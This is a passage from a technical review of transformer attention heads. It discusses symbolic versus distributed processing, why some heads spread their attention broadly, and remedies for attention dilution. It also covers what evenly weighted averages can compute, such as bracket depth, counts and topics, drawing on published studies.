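They also removed heads in order of their measured effect. For all three kinds, the probability of the correct answer quickly fell to zero. When they instead removed the heads with the least effect in the same layers, they had to remove almost all of the model's heads to lower the probability as much. These causal tests used only 20 prompts for copying outputs and another 20 for removing heads, which are small samples, but the contrast is large.

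The variables are not perfectly abstract, because the outputs of the abstraction and induction heads depended mainly on whether a word was an A or a B but also kept some trace of the word itself. Yang and colleagues therefore describe the model as implementing an approximate version of their scheme. The result goes beyond Boleda's definition in that the variables apply to arbitrary words, but it does not meet her strict reading, because the tests did not establish that these heads do nothing else. A three-word pattern with no phrases inside phrases is also a very limited test of constituent structure.

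Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained transformers with the size and layout of GPT-2 small from scratch on a similar task to find out when such mechanisms arise. Three heads in the first layer behaved like symbol abstraction heads, but the other two kinds of head did not appear. Instead, the model stored the two query words in separate parts of the residual stream and gradually rotated these parts so that the correct word was where the output layer could read it.

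The main measure is the flip rate. It is computed by averaging the vectors at the third word of the example for each rule, replacing one rule's average with the other's as the model runs, and counting how often the model then gives the answer the other rule requires. A high flip rate means that the model represents the rule the same way whatever the words are, and uses that representation.

| What varied in the training data | Flip rate with less diversity | Flip rate with more diversity |
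| --- | --- | --- |
| Number of distinct examples | near 0% (200 examples) | 100% (100,000 examples) |
| Vocabulary | 0% (50 words) | close to 100% (500 words or more) |
| Number of rules, with 100 words | 5% (2 rules) | 95% (10 rules) |
| Share of words that always play the same role | near 0% (all words) | 98% (no words) |

The first row is the least informative because models trained on few examples failed to generalise at all. In the last row, models whose training words always played the same role scored near the maximum on ordinary test prompts, yet had almost no abstract representation of the rule. Good performance on a task that looks symbolic is therefore weak evidence of symbolic processing. With a vocabulary of 100, these models also failed when the test prompts reversed the roles.

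The architecture mattered much less. Li and Webb removed several features of the transformer that seem useful for symbolic computation, and the average flip rate stayed at 90% or above. Even a network without attention reached 100% in all five runs. So abstract variables of this simple kind do not depend on attention, whether sharp or not. But the flip rate concerns only one variable with two values, the networks were small, and Li and Webb do not know how the network without attention implements the rule.

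### Klein's argument for a linear format

In *What do Language Models Model?* (2025), the philosopher Colin Klein doubts that transformers process language symbolically in the way that people do. His argument concerns the format of representations, meaning the structure that the operations on them preserve. A set has no order, a list has a linear order, and a tree or graph has further structure, which he calls supralinear. He takes cognitive science to have shown that human language processing needs supralinear formats, and argues that transformers support linear ones at best.

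He starts with transformers like BERT, which attend in both directions. If the input vectors change places, the output vectors change places in the same way but are otherwise unaffected, so the basic operations treat a text as an unordered collection. Word order matters only because the model adds information about position to each vector.

Left-to-right models do impose an order, but later words can never change the vectors of earlier ones. Klein compares "To fish, you need a rod" with "To fish, you are a giant". "Fish" is a verb in the first sentence and a noun in the second, and only the later words show which. He thinks a parser should be able to bind those later words to the structure it has already built. A left-to-right transformer instead gives "fish" the same vectors in both sentences. He suggests that transformers track the states of a simple machine that could have produced their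 training text.

Klein concedes that the argument is not conclusive. He has archived the paper as a draft that he is "not entirely happy with", though he stands by its general argument. The main gap is that a model need not revise the vector at "fish" if a later position can store how to read the word. Klein accepts that later positions could in principle hold the structure of the whole text so far, but he sees no obvious mechanism for it.

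From the vector at a single period, the decoders of McCoy and colleagues typically reconstructed more than half of the complex sentences word for word, so models do gather much of a sentence in one place. But for these sentences, roles based on a word's position, counted from both ends, fitted the vectors much better than roles based on its place in the syntax. This is roughly what Klein would expect. The result may not hold elsewhere in the models, since a model could use syntax in the middle of a sentence without storing it at the end.

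Klein's argument does not depend on how widely heads spread their attention. If it is right, a model with only focused heads would have a linear format too.

### Four senses of "distributed"

When researchers call the processing in attention heads distributed, they can mean at least four things. A head may be broad, meaning that it draws on many text positions at once. A function may be spread over several heads, a possibility that recent work on attention superposition explores. One head may have several unrelated functions. Finally, the categories may have graded boundaries, so that a word can be more or less of an adjective.

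Each of the invented cases below is distributed in only one of these ways.

| Case | Many text positions | Several heads | Several functions in one head | Graded boundaries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One head averages +1 for every opening bracket and −1 for every closing bracket, to check whether their numbers match | Yes | No | No | No |
| Two heads link "its" to its noun, and later layers need the output of both | No | Yes | No | No |
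| One head links "its" to its noun and, in computer code, a closing bracket to its opening bracket | No | No | Yes | No |
| One head attends only to the word before a noun and moves a measure of how adjective-like that word is | No | No | No | Yes |

None of the four properties entails another, since each occurs without the other three, but real heads may well combine several. Under Hinton's definition of "distributed", which Boleda uses, a function is spread over several units and one unit has several functions. The definition does not involve text positions, so a broad head is not necessarily distributed in Hinton's sense.

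The notions of symbolic processing exclude different things. Read strictly, Boleda's definition excludes heads with several functions. It allows several heads to share a function as long as they make up a small part of the network, and it allows broad attention. It is less clear whether the definition excludes graded boundaries. They fit badly with her term "near-discrete", but a small sub-unit could handle a single graded construct and still meet the definition.

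Fodor and Pylyshyn's view rules out graded boundaries between symbols, because a classical rule either applies to an expression or does not. The other three senses concern how a network implements symbols, which Fodor and Pylyshyn considered a separate question. Smolensky's position is the most permissive about implementation, because the same exact program can run whether each variable has its own neurons or all the variables share them. Klein requires structure beyond linear order, which is compatible with all four senses.

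Broad attention fits least well with the scheme of Yang and colleagues, in which each stage relies on attention to particular positions, although the scheme allows several heads per stage and slightly impure variables. *Attention as Binding* (Dhayalkar, 2026) argues more generally, without experiments, that a head that looks up the word filling a certain role needs fairly sparse attention, or it will blur several words together. This holds for a head that has to fetch one item. A head that gathers many items can keep them apart if each value vector already ties a word to its role. For example, the matrix for "cats chase dogs" is a sum over words, and multiplying it by the subject vector still gives "cats".

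## Why some heads spread their attention

A head attends broadly when its scores for different tokens are close together, given how many tokens there are. Long texts, similar keys and the way training works can all produce this, even if the resulting average doesn't help the model. But training may also keep some heads broad because the average is useful.

### Long texts dilute attention

The softmax gives every token a positive weight, so each token added to a text takes a little weight from the others. Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, proved that this dilution has no limit. Suppose that a head's scaled scores always lie between two fixed numbers, *m* and *M*. The numerator of the softmax is then at most *e*<sup>M</sup>, and the denominator, a sum of *n* terms, is at least *n* times *e*<sup>m</sup>. Exchanging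 the two bounds gives a lower limit in the same way:

$$\frac{1}{n}\,e^{-(M-m)}\;\le\;\alpha_{ij}\;\le\;\frac{1}{n}\,e^{M-m}$$

Since *M* − *m* is fixed, every weight shrinks in proportion to 1/*n* as the text grows. Veličković and colleagues also proved that the scores in an ordinary transformer have such bounds. The vocabulary is finite, so the first layer receives vectors from a limited set. An attention head only averages its value vectors, and the feed-forward networks are continuous functions, so a longer text cannot push the vectors beyond a fixed range.

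How much this matters depends on the gap between the best score and the rest. If one token scores *g* higher than *n* − 1 equal rivals, its weight is

$$\frac{e^{g}}{e^{g}+n-1}$$

For a weight of 0.9, the gap has to be ln(9(*n* − 1)).

| Tokens in the text | Gap needed for a weight of 0.9 | Weight with a gap of 5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 3.3 | 0.98 |
| 128 | 7.0 | 0.54 |
| 10,000 | 11.4 | 0.015 |
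| 1,000,000 | 16.0 | 0.00015 |

The first row is the focused head from "Its new plant closed". That head would look broad in a text of 10,000 tokens if the gap between its scores stayed the same. But the gap needed to stay focused grows only with the logarithm of the text's length, so a moderately larger gap can make up for a much longer text.

Heads in trained models often lack the score gap they would need to focus sharply on one token. Veličković and colleagues gave a code file of about 4,000 tokens to two Gemma models and measured the gap between each head's highest and lowest scores. It averaged 5.7 in the 2B model and 5.8 in the 7B model. At that length, a gap of 5.7 limits any single attention weight to about 7%, even if all the other tokens have the lowest score. But the largest gaps were 14.8 in the 2B model and 32.7 in the 7B model, which are enough for almost perfectly sharp attention.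 Larger gaps require larger values in the query and key matrices, and Veličković and colleagues suggest that noise in the training data may keep these values from growing.

Passage length does not explain why BERT's head 1-1 is broad. The head spreads its attention even in passages of up to 128 tokens, where a gap of 7 is enough for sharp attention, and other heads in BERT attend sharply in passages of the same length.

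The most detailed evidence on long texts comes from Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*. They trained a model with 0.6 billion parameters to read a collection of documents and identify the one that answers a query. Training used 256 documents at a time, and testing used up to 10,000, or about a million tokens. They examined layer 19, where the model settles on the first digit of the document's code.

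| Documents | Queries answered correctly | Right document's share of layer 19's attention output | Queries for which at least one head in layer 19 ranks the right document first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 500 | 95.8% | 0.91 | 98% |
| 2,500 | 43.8% | 0.19 | 51% |
| 5,000 | 18.8% | 0.06 | 33% |
| 10,000 | 0.2% | 0.01 | 8% |

The attention output became only about 36% shorter as the number of documents rose from 500 to 10,000, so the layer kept adding a sizeable vector to the residual stream, but nearly all of it came from the wrong documents. At 5,000 documents, at least one of the layer's 16 heads still gave its highest score to the right document for a third of the queries. This measure is generous because it counts a success by any head, and the model has no way to select that head. Still, it shows that dilution can hide a function that a head would clearly have in a shorter text, so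 a head that is broad for this reason may or may not have a function.

Google's Gemini-3-flash, which had no training for this task, fell from 95.0% to 16.2% on the same test. Dilution is a plausible cause there too, but outsiders can't inspect that model's attention.

### Remedies for dilution

One remedy is to multiply the scores by *s* ln *n*, where *s* is a constant, so that the gap grows with the length of the text. The weight in the example above then becomes roughly 1/(1 + *n*<sup>1−sg</sup>), which no longer falls towards zero if *sg* is greater than 1. With 10,000 documents, Gollapudi and colleagues found that this raised accuracy from 0.2% to about 17%. Passing only the 256 highest-scoring documents to the later layers gave 18.8%, close to the 20.2% of a conventional search model of the same size. A learned attention sink reached only 2.5%. Even with the rescaled scores, the right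 document received only 1.9% of the attention in layer 19, up from 0.18%. Such attention would probably still count as broad by any measure of entropy, although the model answered far more queries correctly.

Another remedy replaces the softmax with a function called α-entmax, which can give a token a weight of exactly zero:

$$\alpha\text{-entmax}(z)_i=\big[(\alpha-1)\,z_i-\tau\big]_+^{1/(\alpha-1)}$$

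Here *z<sub>i</sub>* is a token's score, and α is a setting of the function, unrelated to the attention weights α<sub>ij</sub>. The brackets turn negative values into zero, and the threshold τ is the value that makes the weights sum to 1. As α approaches 1, the function becomes the softmax, and a higher α tends to produce more zero weights.

For example, take four tokens with scores of 2, 1.5, 0 and 0. With α at 2, the threshold is 1.25 and the weights are 0.75, 0.25, 0 and 0. The softmax gives 0.53, 0.32, 0.07 and 0.07. If we add a thousand tokens with a score of 0, the weights with α at 2 stay the same, but the softmax weight of the highest-scoring token drops to 0.007.

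Vasylenko, Pitorro and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention*, tested this on small transformers trained on 64-token sequences. One task was to find the value that belongs to a given key. At 1,024 times the training length, the softmax model got 3.0% right and α-entmax got 9.3%. A version of α-entmax that also learned how to rescale each head's scores with length got 95.3%.

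Exact zeros can also hurt accuracy. In a test of copying sequences 16 times longer than those in training, plain α-entmax got 0.2% right and softmax got 99.4%. Copying requires one particular token at each step, so the likely problem is that α-entmax sometimes gave that token a weight of zero. Keeping a little weight on every token may therefore help prevent this failure, even in a head whose job is to find a single token.

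### Keys that look alike

In *Hopfield Networks Is All You Need* (2020), Ramsauer, Schäfl and colleagues describe attention as a lookup in an associative memory, a system that stores patterns and returns the one most similar to a given cue. The keys are the stored patterns and the query is the cue. What comes back depends on how well separated the keys are. They define the separation of a key *k<sub>i</sub>* as the dot product of the key with itself minus its largest dot product with any other key:

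$$\Delta_i = k_i\cdot k_i-\max_{j\neq i}\,k_i\cdot k_j$$

Suppose there are four keys, and the query is identical to the first. The head works in one of three regimes, depending on the separation.

| Scaled scores | Attention weights | Regime |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5, 0, 0, 0 | 0.98, 0.007, 0.007, 0.007 | Retrieves one item |
| 5, 4.9, 0, 0 | 0.52, 0.47, 0.004, 0.004 | Averages over a cluster of similar items |
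| 5, 4.9, 4.9, 4.9 | 0.27, 0.24, 0.24, 0.24 | Averages over everything |

The highest score is the same in all three rows. The last head is broad because its keys are nearly identical in the directions that affect the scores. A very short query vector would have the same effect, since it makes every score small however well separated the keys are.

This account also connects with dilution. Ramsauer and colleagues' bound on the error in retrieving a single item grows in proportion to the number of other keys and shrinks exponentially as the separation between keys increases. A longer text therefore needs better-separated keys, and the required separation again grows with the logarithm of the text's length.

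"Hopfield Networks is All You Need" measured how widely BERT's heads spread their attention. It counted the smallest number of tokens that together receive 90% of a head's weight, and took the median over many texts. For some heads this was more than half of all tokens, or over 256 in a text of 512. These heads were common in the lower layers and made up most of the first layer. Heads that needed no more than 16 tokens were common in layers 6 to 8. Some of these may only appear focused because the separator tokens are strong attention sinks in those layers.

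A first-layer head's input contains little more than each token's identity and position, so the head can hardly separate keys by features such as grammatical role. But it can still attend narrowly when token identity is enough to pick out a key. *Adaptively Sparse Transformers* (Correia, Niculae and Martins, 2019) describes a first-layer head in a translation model that, from a question word such as "what", puts nearly all its weight on the question mark at the end of the sentence.

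When a head averages over a cluster of keys, the cluster is a clue to what the head does, because something in the query and key matrices must have made those keys similar and set them apart from the others. A cluster of words about the weather, for example, is a good clue. If the head averages over all its keys, we learn only that it does not separate them, which could be because it needs all of them or because it needs none.

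### Training starts from broad attention

Before training, the query and key matrices contain small random numbers, so the attention scores are close to zero and the weights are nearly even. A head therefore normally starts with broad attention, which becomes sharper only through training. Training rewards only better predictions, so it doesn't favour attention patterns that people can describe.

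The formula for the learning signal shows when a head will stay broad. If *g* is the gradient of the prediction error with respect to the head's output *o<sub>i</sub>*, then the gradient with respect to one score *s<sub>ij</sub>* is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial s_{ij}}=\alpha_{ij}\;g\cdot(v_j-o_i)$$

When a head attends evenly to *n* tokens, each weight α<sub>ij</sub> is 1/*n*, so each score receives only a weak training signal. These signals can add up because all tokens share the same query and key matrices. But they add up to nothing if the head's output does not affect the predictions, or if no kind of token has a more useful value vector than the average. The signal also disappears when a head attends to only one token, because its output *o<sub>i</sub>* then equals that token's value vector. A head can therefore get stuck attending either evenly or to a single token.

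Measurements during training fit this picture fairly well. *Knowledge Entropy Decay during Language Model Pretraining Hinders New Knowledge Acquisition* (2024) reports that attention entropy falls steeply at first and then more gradually. *$S^3$* (2026) reports that in Pythia-1.4B the entire fall occurs within about the first 2% of training steps. Ramsauer and colleagues followed a small BERT model through 1.45 million steps and found that many middle-layer heads became sharp after 9,000 to 10,000 steps, just as the prediction error dropped. These heads hardly changed afterwards.

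The timing suggests that sharp attention helped the model, although Ramsauer and colleagues wondered whether it might be an artefact. A fall in average entropy does not prove that heads are specialising, because growing attention sinks would also lower it.

Entropy falls more in some heads than in others. Chen and colleagues trained a model with 573 million parameters from scratch and recorded the entropy of every head. Entropy generally fell, but the entropies of heads within the same layer diverged, early in the deep layers and more gradually in the shallow ones. A head may stay broad because it never needed to change or because an even average was useful from the start, and its entropy curve would look the same in both cases.

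Chen and colleagues also compared Qwen3-0.6B with Qwen3-1.7B, which have the same number of layers and heads, and found that the same heads tended to be broad in both. They attribute this to the architecture. But the heads within a layer are interchangeable before training, so the architecture alone cannot determine which ones end up broad. I suspect the two models share some of their training history.

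Other experiments suggest that sharpness is a by-product of learning something useful. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) reports that models first trained on abstract, rule-generated data developed a few sharp heads, and that these heads contained what helped on later tasks. In one model, five of the eight heads had an entropy of about 0.8 and the other three about 3.0. Forcing attention to be sharp without the abstract data did not bring the same benefit.

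*Transformers Learn Faster with Semantic Focus* (Ram, Clarkson and colleagues, 2025) reports more success with a different constraint, which lets models attend only to their highest-scoring tokens. On tasks with artificial, rule-governed languages, these models learned faster than ordinary ones and generalised at least as well. Models restricted to fixed patterns, such as attending only to nearby tokens, had no such advantage. At least on these tasks, the small weights that ordinary attention gives to low-scoring tokens seem to have been unnecessary, and may have been there only because the softmax cannot produce zeros.

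A head that is broad because training never sharpened it may have no function. It could also have several weak functions, if each improves the predictions a little and sharpening the head for one would harm the others.

### Heads that learn how sparse to be

The remaining possibility is that some heads stay broad because the average itself is useful. One way to look for evidence is to make it easy for heads to ignore tokens and see whether they all learn to do so. Correia and colleagues did this with translation models by replacing the softmax with α-entmax and learning a separate α between 1 and 2 for each head.

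Only some of the heads became sparse. In the part of the English–German model that reads the source sentence, the heads fell into two groups, a sparse one with α close to 2 and a denser one with α between 1 and 1.5. Many heads gave at least some weight to every token. Most of the heads shown became denser at first as α fell, and some turned sparse only after about a thousand steps. In one head, α fell to about 1.3 before rising to nearly 2, making it one of the sparsest. The finished model scored 26.9 on BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality, compared with 26.0 for a model with the ordinary softmax, so the dense heads do not look like a sign of failed training.

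A low α does not make a head broad, so this is weaker evidence for useful averages than it may seem. The head that links question words to question marks had an α of only 1.05, yet it put 99.5% of its weight on the question mark when the current word was a question word. Another head, with an α of 1.18, attended mainly to the previous token. Correia and colleagues measured density as the number of tokens with a weight above zero, so a head can be completely dense and still have very low entropy. Their results show that many heads did not need exact zeros, but not that these heads needed a broad average.

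In later work, Vasylenko and colleagues let each head of a 120-million-parameter language model learn how its scores should change with the length of the text, and the heads learned clearly different patterns. This suggests that no single degree of sharpness suits every head, but like the earlier work, it does not show that the broader heads compute anything useful.

Correia and colleagues also found that heads in the last layers were denser on average than those in the first, whereas in BERT the first layer is the broadest. The measures, models and training tasks all differ, but the contrast still makes it harder to argue that early layers have to average over the whole text. If BERT's head 1-1 does compute a useful average, BERT's own training task probably encouraged this. Finding out would require examining what the average contains and how the model uses it.

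## What a broad average can and cannot carry

A head with perfectly even attention outputs the mean of the value vectors. In the first layer, this mean contains almost no information about word order, but it can hold an exact count, which is enough to track how deeply brackets are nested. A broad head's contribution therefore depends on its value vectors and on how later layers use the average.

### The mean of the value vectors

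If a head gives each of *n* tokens a weight of 1/*n*, its output is

$$o=\sum_{j=1}^{n}\frac{1}{n}\,x_j\,W_{OV}=\bar{x}\,W_{OV}\qquad\text{where}\qquad \bar{x}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}x_j$$

The OV circuit is linear, so the head would produce the same output if it averaged the incoming vectors first and applied the OV circuit once. The text affects the output only through that mean, which is why Clark and colleagues speak of a bag of vectors. In the first layer, the mean is close to a list of how often each word occurs in the passage. BERT's vocabulary has about 30,000 tokens and each of its heads works with 64 dimensions, so a head can preserve only some combinations of these frequencies, which the OV circuit determines.

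Suppose one entry of the value vector is 1 for past-tense verbs and 0 for everything else. If 8 of the 128 tokens in a passage are past-tense verbs, that entry of the average is 0.0625, the share of tokens that are past-tense verbs. The average also preserves information about topic, language and register, because many words each provide a little evidence for the same topic, language or register.

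Averaging makes weak hints spread across many words easier to detect. Suppose each word of a French text adds 0.3 in a "French" direction, on top of random variation with a standard deviation of 1. A single word is then weak evidence of the language. Over 100 independent words, the average is still about 0.3, but its standard deviation is only 0.1, so the language is easy to detect. A fact that depends on a single word becomes harder to detect. If one "not" adds 1 in some direction, it adds only 0.01 to the average, which is lost in the noise unless the other words add little or nothing in that direction.

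An average also preserves proportions but not totals. A text and the same text written twice have the same mean, so a head that attends equally to every token cannot distinguish them without other information about their length.

### What happens to word order

BERT adds a vector for each word to a vector for its position. With *t* for the word vectors and *p* for the position vectors, the mean for "dog bites man" is

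$$\bar{x}=\tfrac{1}{3}\,(t_{\text{dog}}+t_{\text{bites}}+t_{\text{man}})+\tfrac{1}{3}\,(p_1+p_2+p_3)$$

"Man bites dog" has the same mean as "dog bites man" because its sum contains the same six vectors, three for words and three for positions. The sum doesn't show which word was in which position. Many newer models build position into the attention scores instead, so a first-layer head that attends perfectly evenly gets no information about position.

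This limit applies only to what the head adds to the residual stream. The stream at each position still contains the word and, in BERT, its position, so other heads can use the word order. Several features of real transformers also make the head's average differ between the two sentences.

One is layer normalisation, which rescales each vector to a standard size, and which BERT applies before the first layer. For example, let the vectors for "dog" and "man" be (3, 0) and (0, 1), and those for the first and last positions be (0, 0) and (0, 4). If we ignore "bites", these vectors add up to (3, 5) in either order. But if we add each word's vector to its position's vector and rescale the result to length 1 before summing, we get (1, 1) with the dog first and (0.6, 1.8) with the man first. (Layer normalisation also subtracts the mean of a vector's entries, which this example ignores.) In a trained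 model, the size of the difference depends on how much the vectors' lengths vary.

Slightly uneven weights have a similar effect if they depend on position. If the three positions get weights of 0.35, 0.33 and 0.32, the outputs for the two sentences differ by 0.03 times the difference between the value vectors of "dog" and "man". A later layer could amplify this trace of word order. But if the weights depend only on the words, each word has the same weight in both sentences and the outputs are still identical.

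In a left-to-right model, each position averages only over the text so far. At the third word, both sentences give the same average, but at the first word one gives "dog" and the other "man". A second uniform head that averages these running averages can therefore tell the sentences apart:

| Share of the second head's output | "dog bites man" | "man bites dog" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| dog | 0.61 | 0.11 |
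| bites | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| man | 0.11 | 0.61 |

Earlier words get more weight because they appear in more of the running averages, so two layers of completely even attention are enough to recover which words came first.

Another reason why loss of word order is mainly a problem for the first layer is that the vectors in later layers may already tie each word to its role, as in the matrix for "cats chase dogs". An even average can preserve these ties. BERT's head 1-1 is in the first layer, and BERT has no left-to-right restriction, so the head's output should be largely unaffected by word order, apart from the effects of normalisation and uneven weights.

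### Counting brackets exactly

If each opening bracket has the value +1 and each closing bracket −1, the values in "( ( ) (" add up to 2. A head that attends equally to all four brackets outputs their mean, 0.5. Multiplying that by the length, 4, gives 2, the number of brackets still open. Attention spread as broadly as possible can therefore yield an exact count that describes the string's structure.

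The multiplication needs the length, which the mean alone does not provide. After one opening bracket the mean is 1, and after two it is still 1. Many models place a start marker before the text, which solves the problem if the marker has a value of 0 in the bracket entry and 1 in a second entry, where all brackets have 0.

| String so far | Mean without a marker | Bracket entry with a marker | Marker entry | Bracket entry ÷ marker entry |
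| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ( | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |
| ( ( | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 2 |
| ( | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 |
| ( ( | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 2 |

Layer normalisation can replace the division. The pairs (0.67, 0.33) and (0.40, 0.20) point in the same direction, so they become identical when rescaled to the same magnitude. The result depends only on the depth, not on the string's length.

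Bhattamishra, Ahuja and Goyal (2020), in *On the Ability and Limitations of Transformers to Recognize Formal Languages*, used the +1 and −1 coding to prove that transformers can recognise balanced brackets. They set all keys to zero, which makes every attention weight equal. A string is balanced if the mean is never negative and ends at zero, so this test needs no multiplication. Numerical precision limits the string length the construction can handle, but that length grows exponentially with the number of bits.

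They also checked whether training leads to the same solution. They trained small transformers to predict which symbols could come next in strings with two types of brackets. Each type had to balance, but the types could overlap, as in "( { ) }". Training strings had up to 50 symbols. The table shows the percentage of test strings on which the model was right at every step.

| Position information | Up to 50 symbols | 51–100 | 101–150 |
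| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Left-to-right restriction only | 100 | 100 | 93.0 |
| Vectors for absolute position | 100 | 85.2 | 63.3 |
| Relative position | 100 | 51.6 | 3.8 |

In a model that did well on longer strings, the head spread its attention evenly, and its output correlated at 0.99 with depth divided by length. The value vectors of opening and closing brackets had opposite signs and similar sizes. Nobody had built this solution into the model, so gradient descent can find a way to count exactly using even attention, at least in a tiny network with a task that rewards it.

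Slightly different tasks were harder. When a special symbol meant "forget everything so far and start again", one-layer models were right on only 45% of strings of familiar length, because the even average still included the brackets before the symbol. Two-layer models reached 100%. The models also failed to learn to tell whether a string contains an even number of 1s. Their accuracy was 69% at familiar lengths and zero on longer strings. The answer depends only on the number of 1s, not their order, but it changes each time that number goes up by one, so a single threshold on the average does not help.

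Yang and Chiang (2024), in *Counting Like Transformers*, defined a formal logic whose basic operation is to count how many positions so far have some property. They proved that a left-to-right transformer with even attention can evaluate any formula in this logic. Even attention divides all counts at one position by the same number, so the feed-forward networks can compare them correctly without undoing the division.

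Counts can be nested, which makes them sensitive to word order. To reject ") (", for example, one layer counts both kinds of bracket at every position, and a second layer counts the positions where closing brackets outnumber opening ones. Yang and Chiang also showed that nested counts can detect any given sequence of symbols, even with other symbols in between. For "dog", "bites" and "man", this takes three layers. But their logic does not seem able to express that two identical symbols are next to each other, which a head that attends to the previous word could easily detect.

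In the other direction, they proved that any left-to-right transformer with fixed-precision numbers and no position encoding can be translated into their logic. So sharp heads do not let such a transformer recognise any formal language that evenly spread attention cannot. But the translated network might be far larger and would need greater precision for longer texts, so the proof does not imply that trained models can do without sharp heads.

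### Nested brackets of two types

Nesting depth alone does not determine whether the next closing bracket should be round or curly. The usual solution is a stack, a list of the brackets still open, with the most recent on top. One would expect a head that helps with this task to attend to the last bracket still open.

Wen, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, proved that even attention is enough here as well, as long as there is a limit on the depth. The first layer computes the depth, which lets the model label each bracket with its type and level. In the second layer, the two brackets of a pair have value vectors that cancel. Take the string "( {":

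| Bracket | Level | Contribution to the sum |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ( | 1 | +round₁ |
| { | 2 | +curly₂ |
| ( | 3 | +round₃ |
| ) | 3 | −round₃ |

The sum is round₁ + curly₂, which is what a stack would hold. The current depth is 2 and the open bracket at level 2 is curly, so a closing bracket has to be curly. The limit on depth matters because each combination of type and level needs its own direction in the value vectors. Without such a limit, the task seems not to be expressible in Yang and Chiang's logic.

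Spreading attention evenly is only one of many patterns that work. If the first layer provides only type and depth, optimal prediction at every length requires what Wen and colleagues call a balance condition. An opening bracket and its partner may receive different scores, but the difference between those scores must be the same for every closing bracket that attends to them. The value vectors can then compensate for the difference, so that the pair still cancels. Most attention patterns that meet this condition do not resemble a stack.

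Wen and colleagues trained transformers with two layers and one head per layer to find out which solutions training produces. The training strings had fewer than 28 brackets, with two types and at most four levels. All the models chose the right closing bracket at least 97% of the time. Yet most attention maps in the second layer did not single out the last open bracket, and maps from different random starting points had little in common. On one test string, the average squared difference between two maps was 2.20 with position encoding and 2.27 without, compared with 2.85 for random maps. When the researchers fixed all attention weights to be equal and trained the rest of the model, accuracy was above 99%.

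The models did worse on strings of 400 to 500 brackets. An extra training objective improved their performance on these strings and brought them closer to the balance condition. The objective penalised them for changing their prediction when a balanced group of brackets was added in front. How closely a model meets the condition is therefore some indication of how well it has learned the general rule, although the map need not look like the rule.

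Neat attention patterns could be just as misleading. Wen and colleagues also trained transformers to copy bracket strings. Some of these models had heads that attended to closing brackets. This looks like a grammatical function, but it doesn't help with copying, because the residual stream already contains each symbol and the models could copy without attention.

The experiments used very small models trained on artificial strings, whereas a head in BERT has to serve many purposes at once. The results are still a strong counterexample to the idea that an attention map reveals the type of computation, because the same discrete rule can underlie a sharp, irregular or completely even pattern.

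### Counting in trained language models

A model trained on real Python code also averages over brackets. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers in which most weights are zero (all but about one in a thousand in the sparsest models), so that the remaining connections are easier to trace. They studied how one of these models predicts whether a list needs one closing bracket or two.

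A head in the second layer has a query close to zero, so it spreads its attention evenly over the text. It averages a signal that marks opening brackets and writes the result to the residual stream as a graded measure of nesting depth. A head in the fourth layer turns this measure into a yes-or-no decision. It uses the measure as its query and has a strong attention sink. If the depth is low, its attention goes to the sink and nothing happens. If the depth is high enough, its attention moves to the text and the head signals that two brackets are needed.

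Gao and colleagues used this understanding to predict the model's mistakes. An unmatched opening bracket in an earlier comment made the model close a simple list with two brackets. Making a nested list very long diluted the average, and the model then predicted too few closing brackets. Long lists also caused this error in ordinary dense models of similar ability, which suggests that they use a similar mechanism, although nobody has traced it.

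The circuit is cruder than the mathematical construction. As Gao and colleagues describe it, the average registers opening brackets but does not subtract closing ones or correct for length. This approximation works on typical code. A broad head can count exactly, but training may produce only an approximation when the data do not require exact counting.

Larger models show both the use and the weakness of counting with broad attention. In *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations*, Shan, Hu and colleagues (2026) hid short records in long passages and asked models to count them. Just before the model answered, some heads in Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-E4B spread their attention over most of the records. With 2 to 10 records, the attention was spread as widely as if it were divided evenly among about 80% of them. Removing these heads changed the answer by 54.5% of the true count in Qwen and 24.7%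 in Gemma, compared with 4.0% and 6.0% for random heads in the same layers.

But the counts were unreliable. Across 12 groups of models answering without written reasoning, median accuracy in passages of 1,000 tokens was 100% for 3 records, 30% for 10 and 0% for 20. The bracket construction is exact because every opening bracket contributes the same amount, but in Qwen the vector at the end of a record only roughly reflected how many records had appeared so far. With ten records, a simple classifier recovered the right number from that vector 46% of the time. Shan and colleagues suggest that noise from individual records builds up in the average.

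When the same models could reason in writing first, they listed the records one by one, using heads that attended to the next record at each step. This raised accuracy by 28 to 63 percentage points, averaged over all counts and lengths up to 20,000 tokens. Focused attention in several steps was clearly the better method for exact counting of scattered items.

Sharp and broad attention can also alternate within one head. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) describes heads that help a model track how many characters a line contains. Each head attends only to the last line break for a certain number of tokens, then begins to spread its attention over the text. The heads switch at different distances from the line break, and their summed outputs give the count. These heads would be hard to classify as simply broad or focused.

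### How an average comes to track topics

Topic is the most obvious thing a broad average could carry, since a document's words are usually enough to identify its topic, whatever their order. Li, Li and Risteski (2023), in *How Do Transformers Learn Topic Structure*, analysed how a one-layer transformer learns topics from artificial documents in which word order carried no information. Each topic had its own ten words, and a typical document mixed words from two to four of ten topics. The model had to restore masked words, much as BERT does.

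The analysis first fixes the attention weights to be equal and solves for the best value matrix. With that matrix, each visible word raises the scores of all words from its own topic and no others. If 60% of the visible words are about the weather and 40% about football, the average favours weather words over football words for the masked position in the same proportion. Training only the value matrix worked almost as well as training everything. The word vectors can do the same job if words on one topic get similar vectors. In either case, the attention map would show no pattern even though the head tracked the topic.

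Ordinary training went through two stages. For about the first 400 steps, the value matrix grew while the query and key matrices stayed near zero and attention was nearly even. The queries and keys then grew for the next 600 steps or so. The value matrix grows first because its learning signal is multiplied by the attention weights, which always sum to 1, while the signals for the query and key matrices are each multiplied by the other matrix, which starts near zero. The average therefore has to become informative before training can push the head to favour some words over others.

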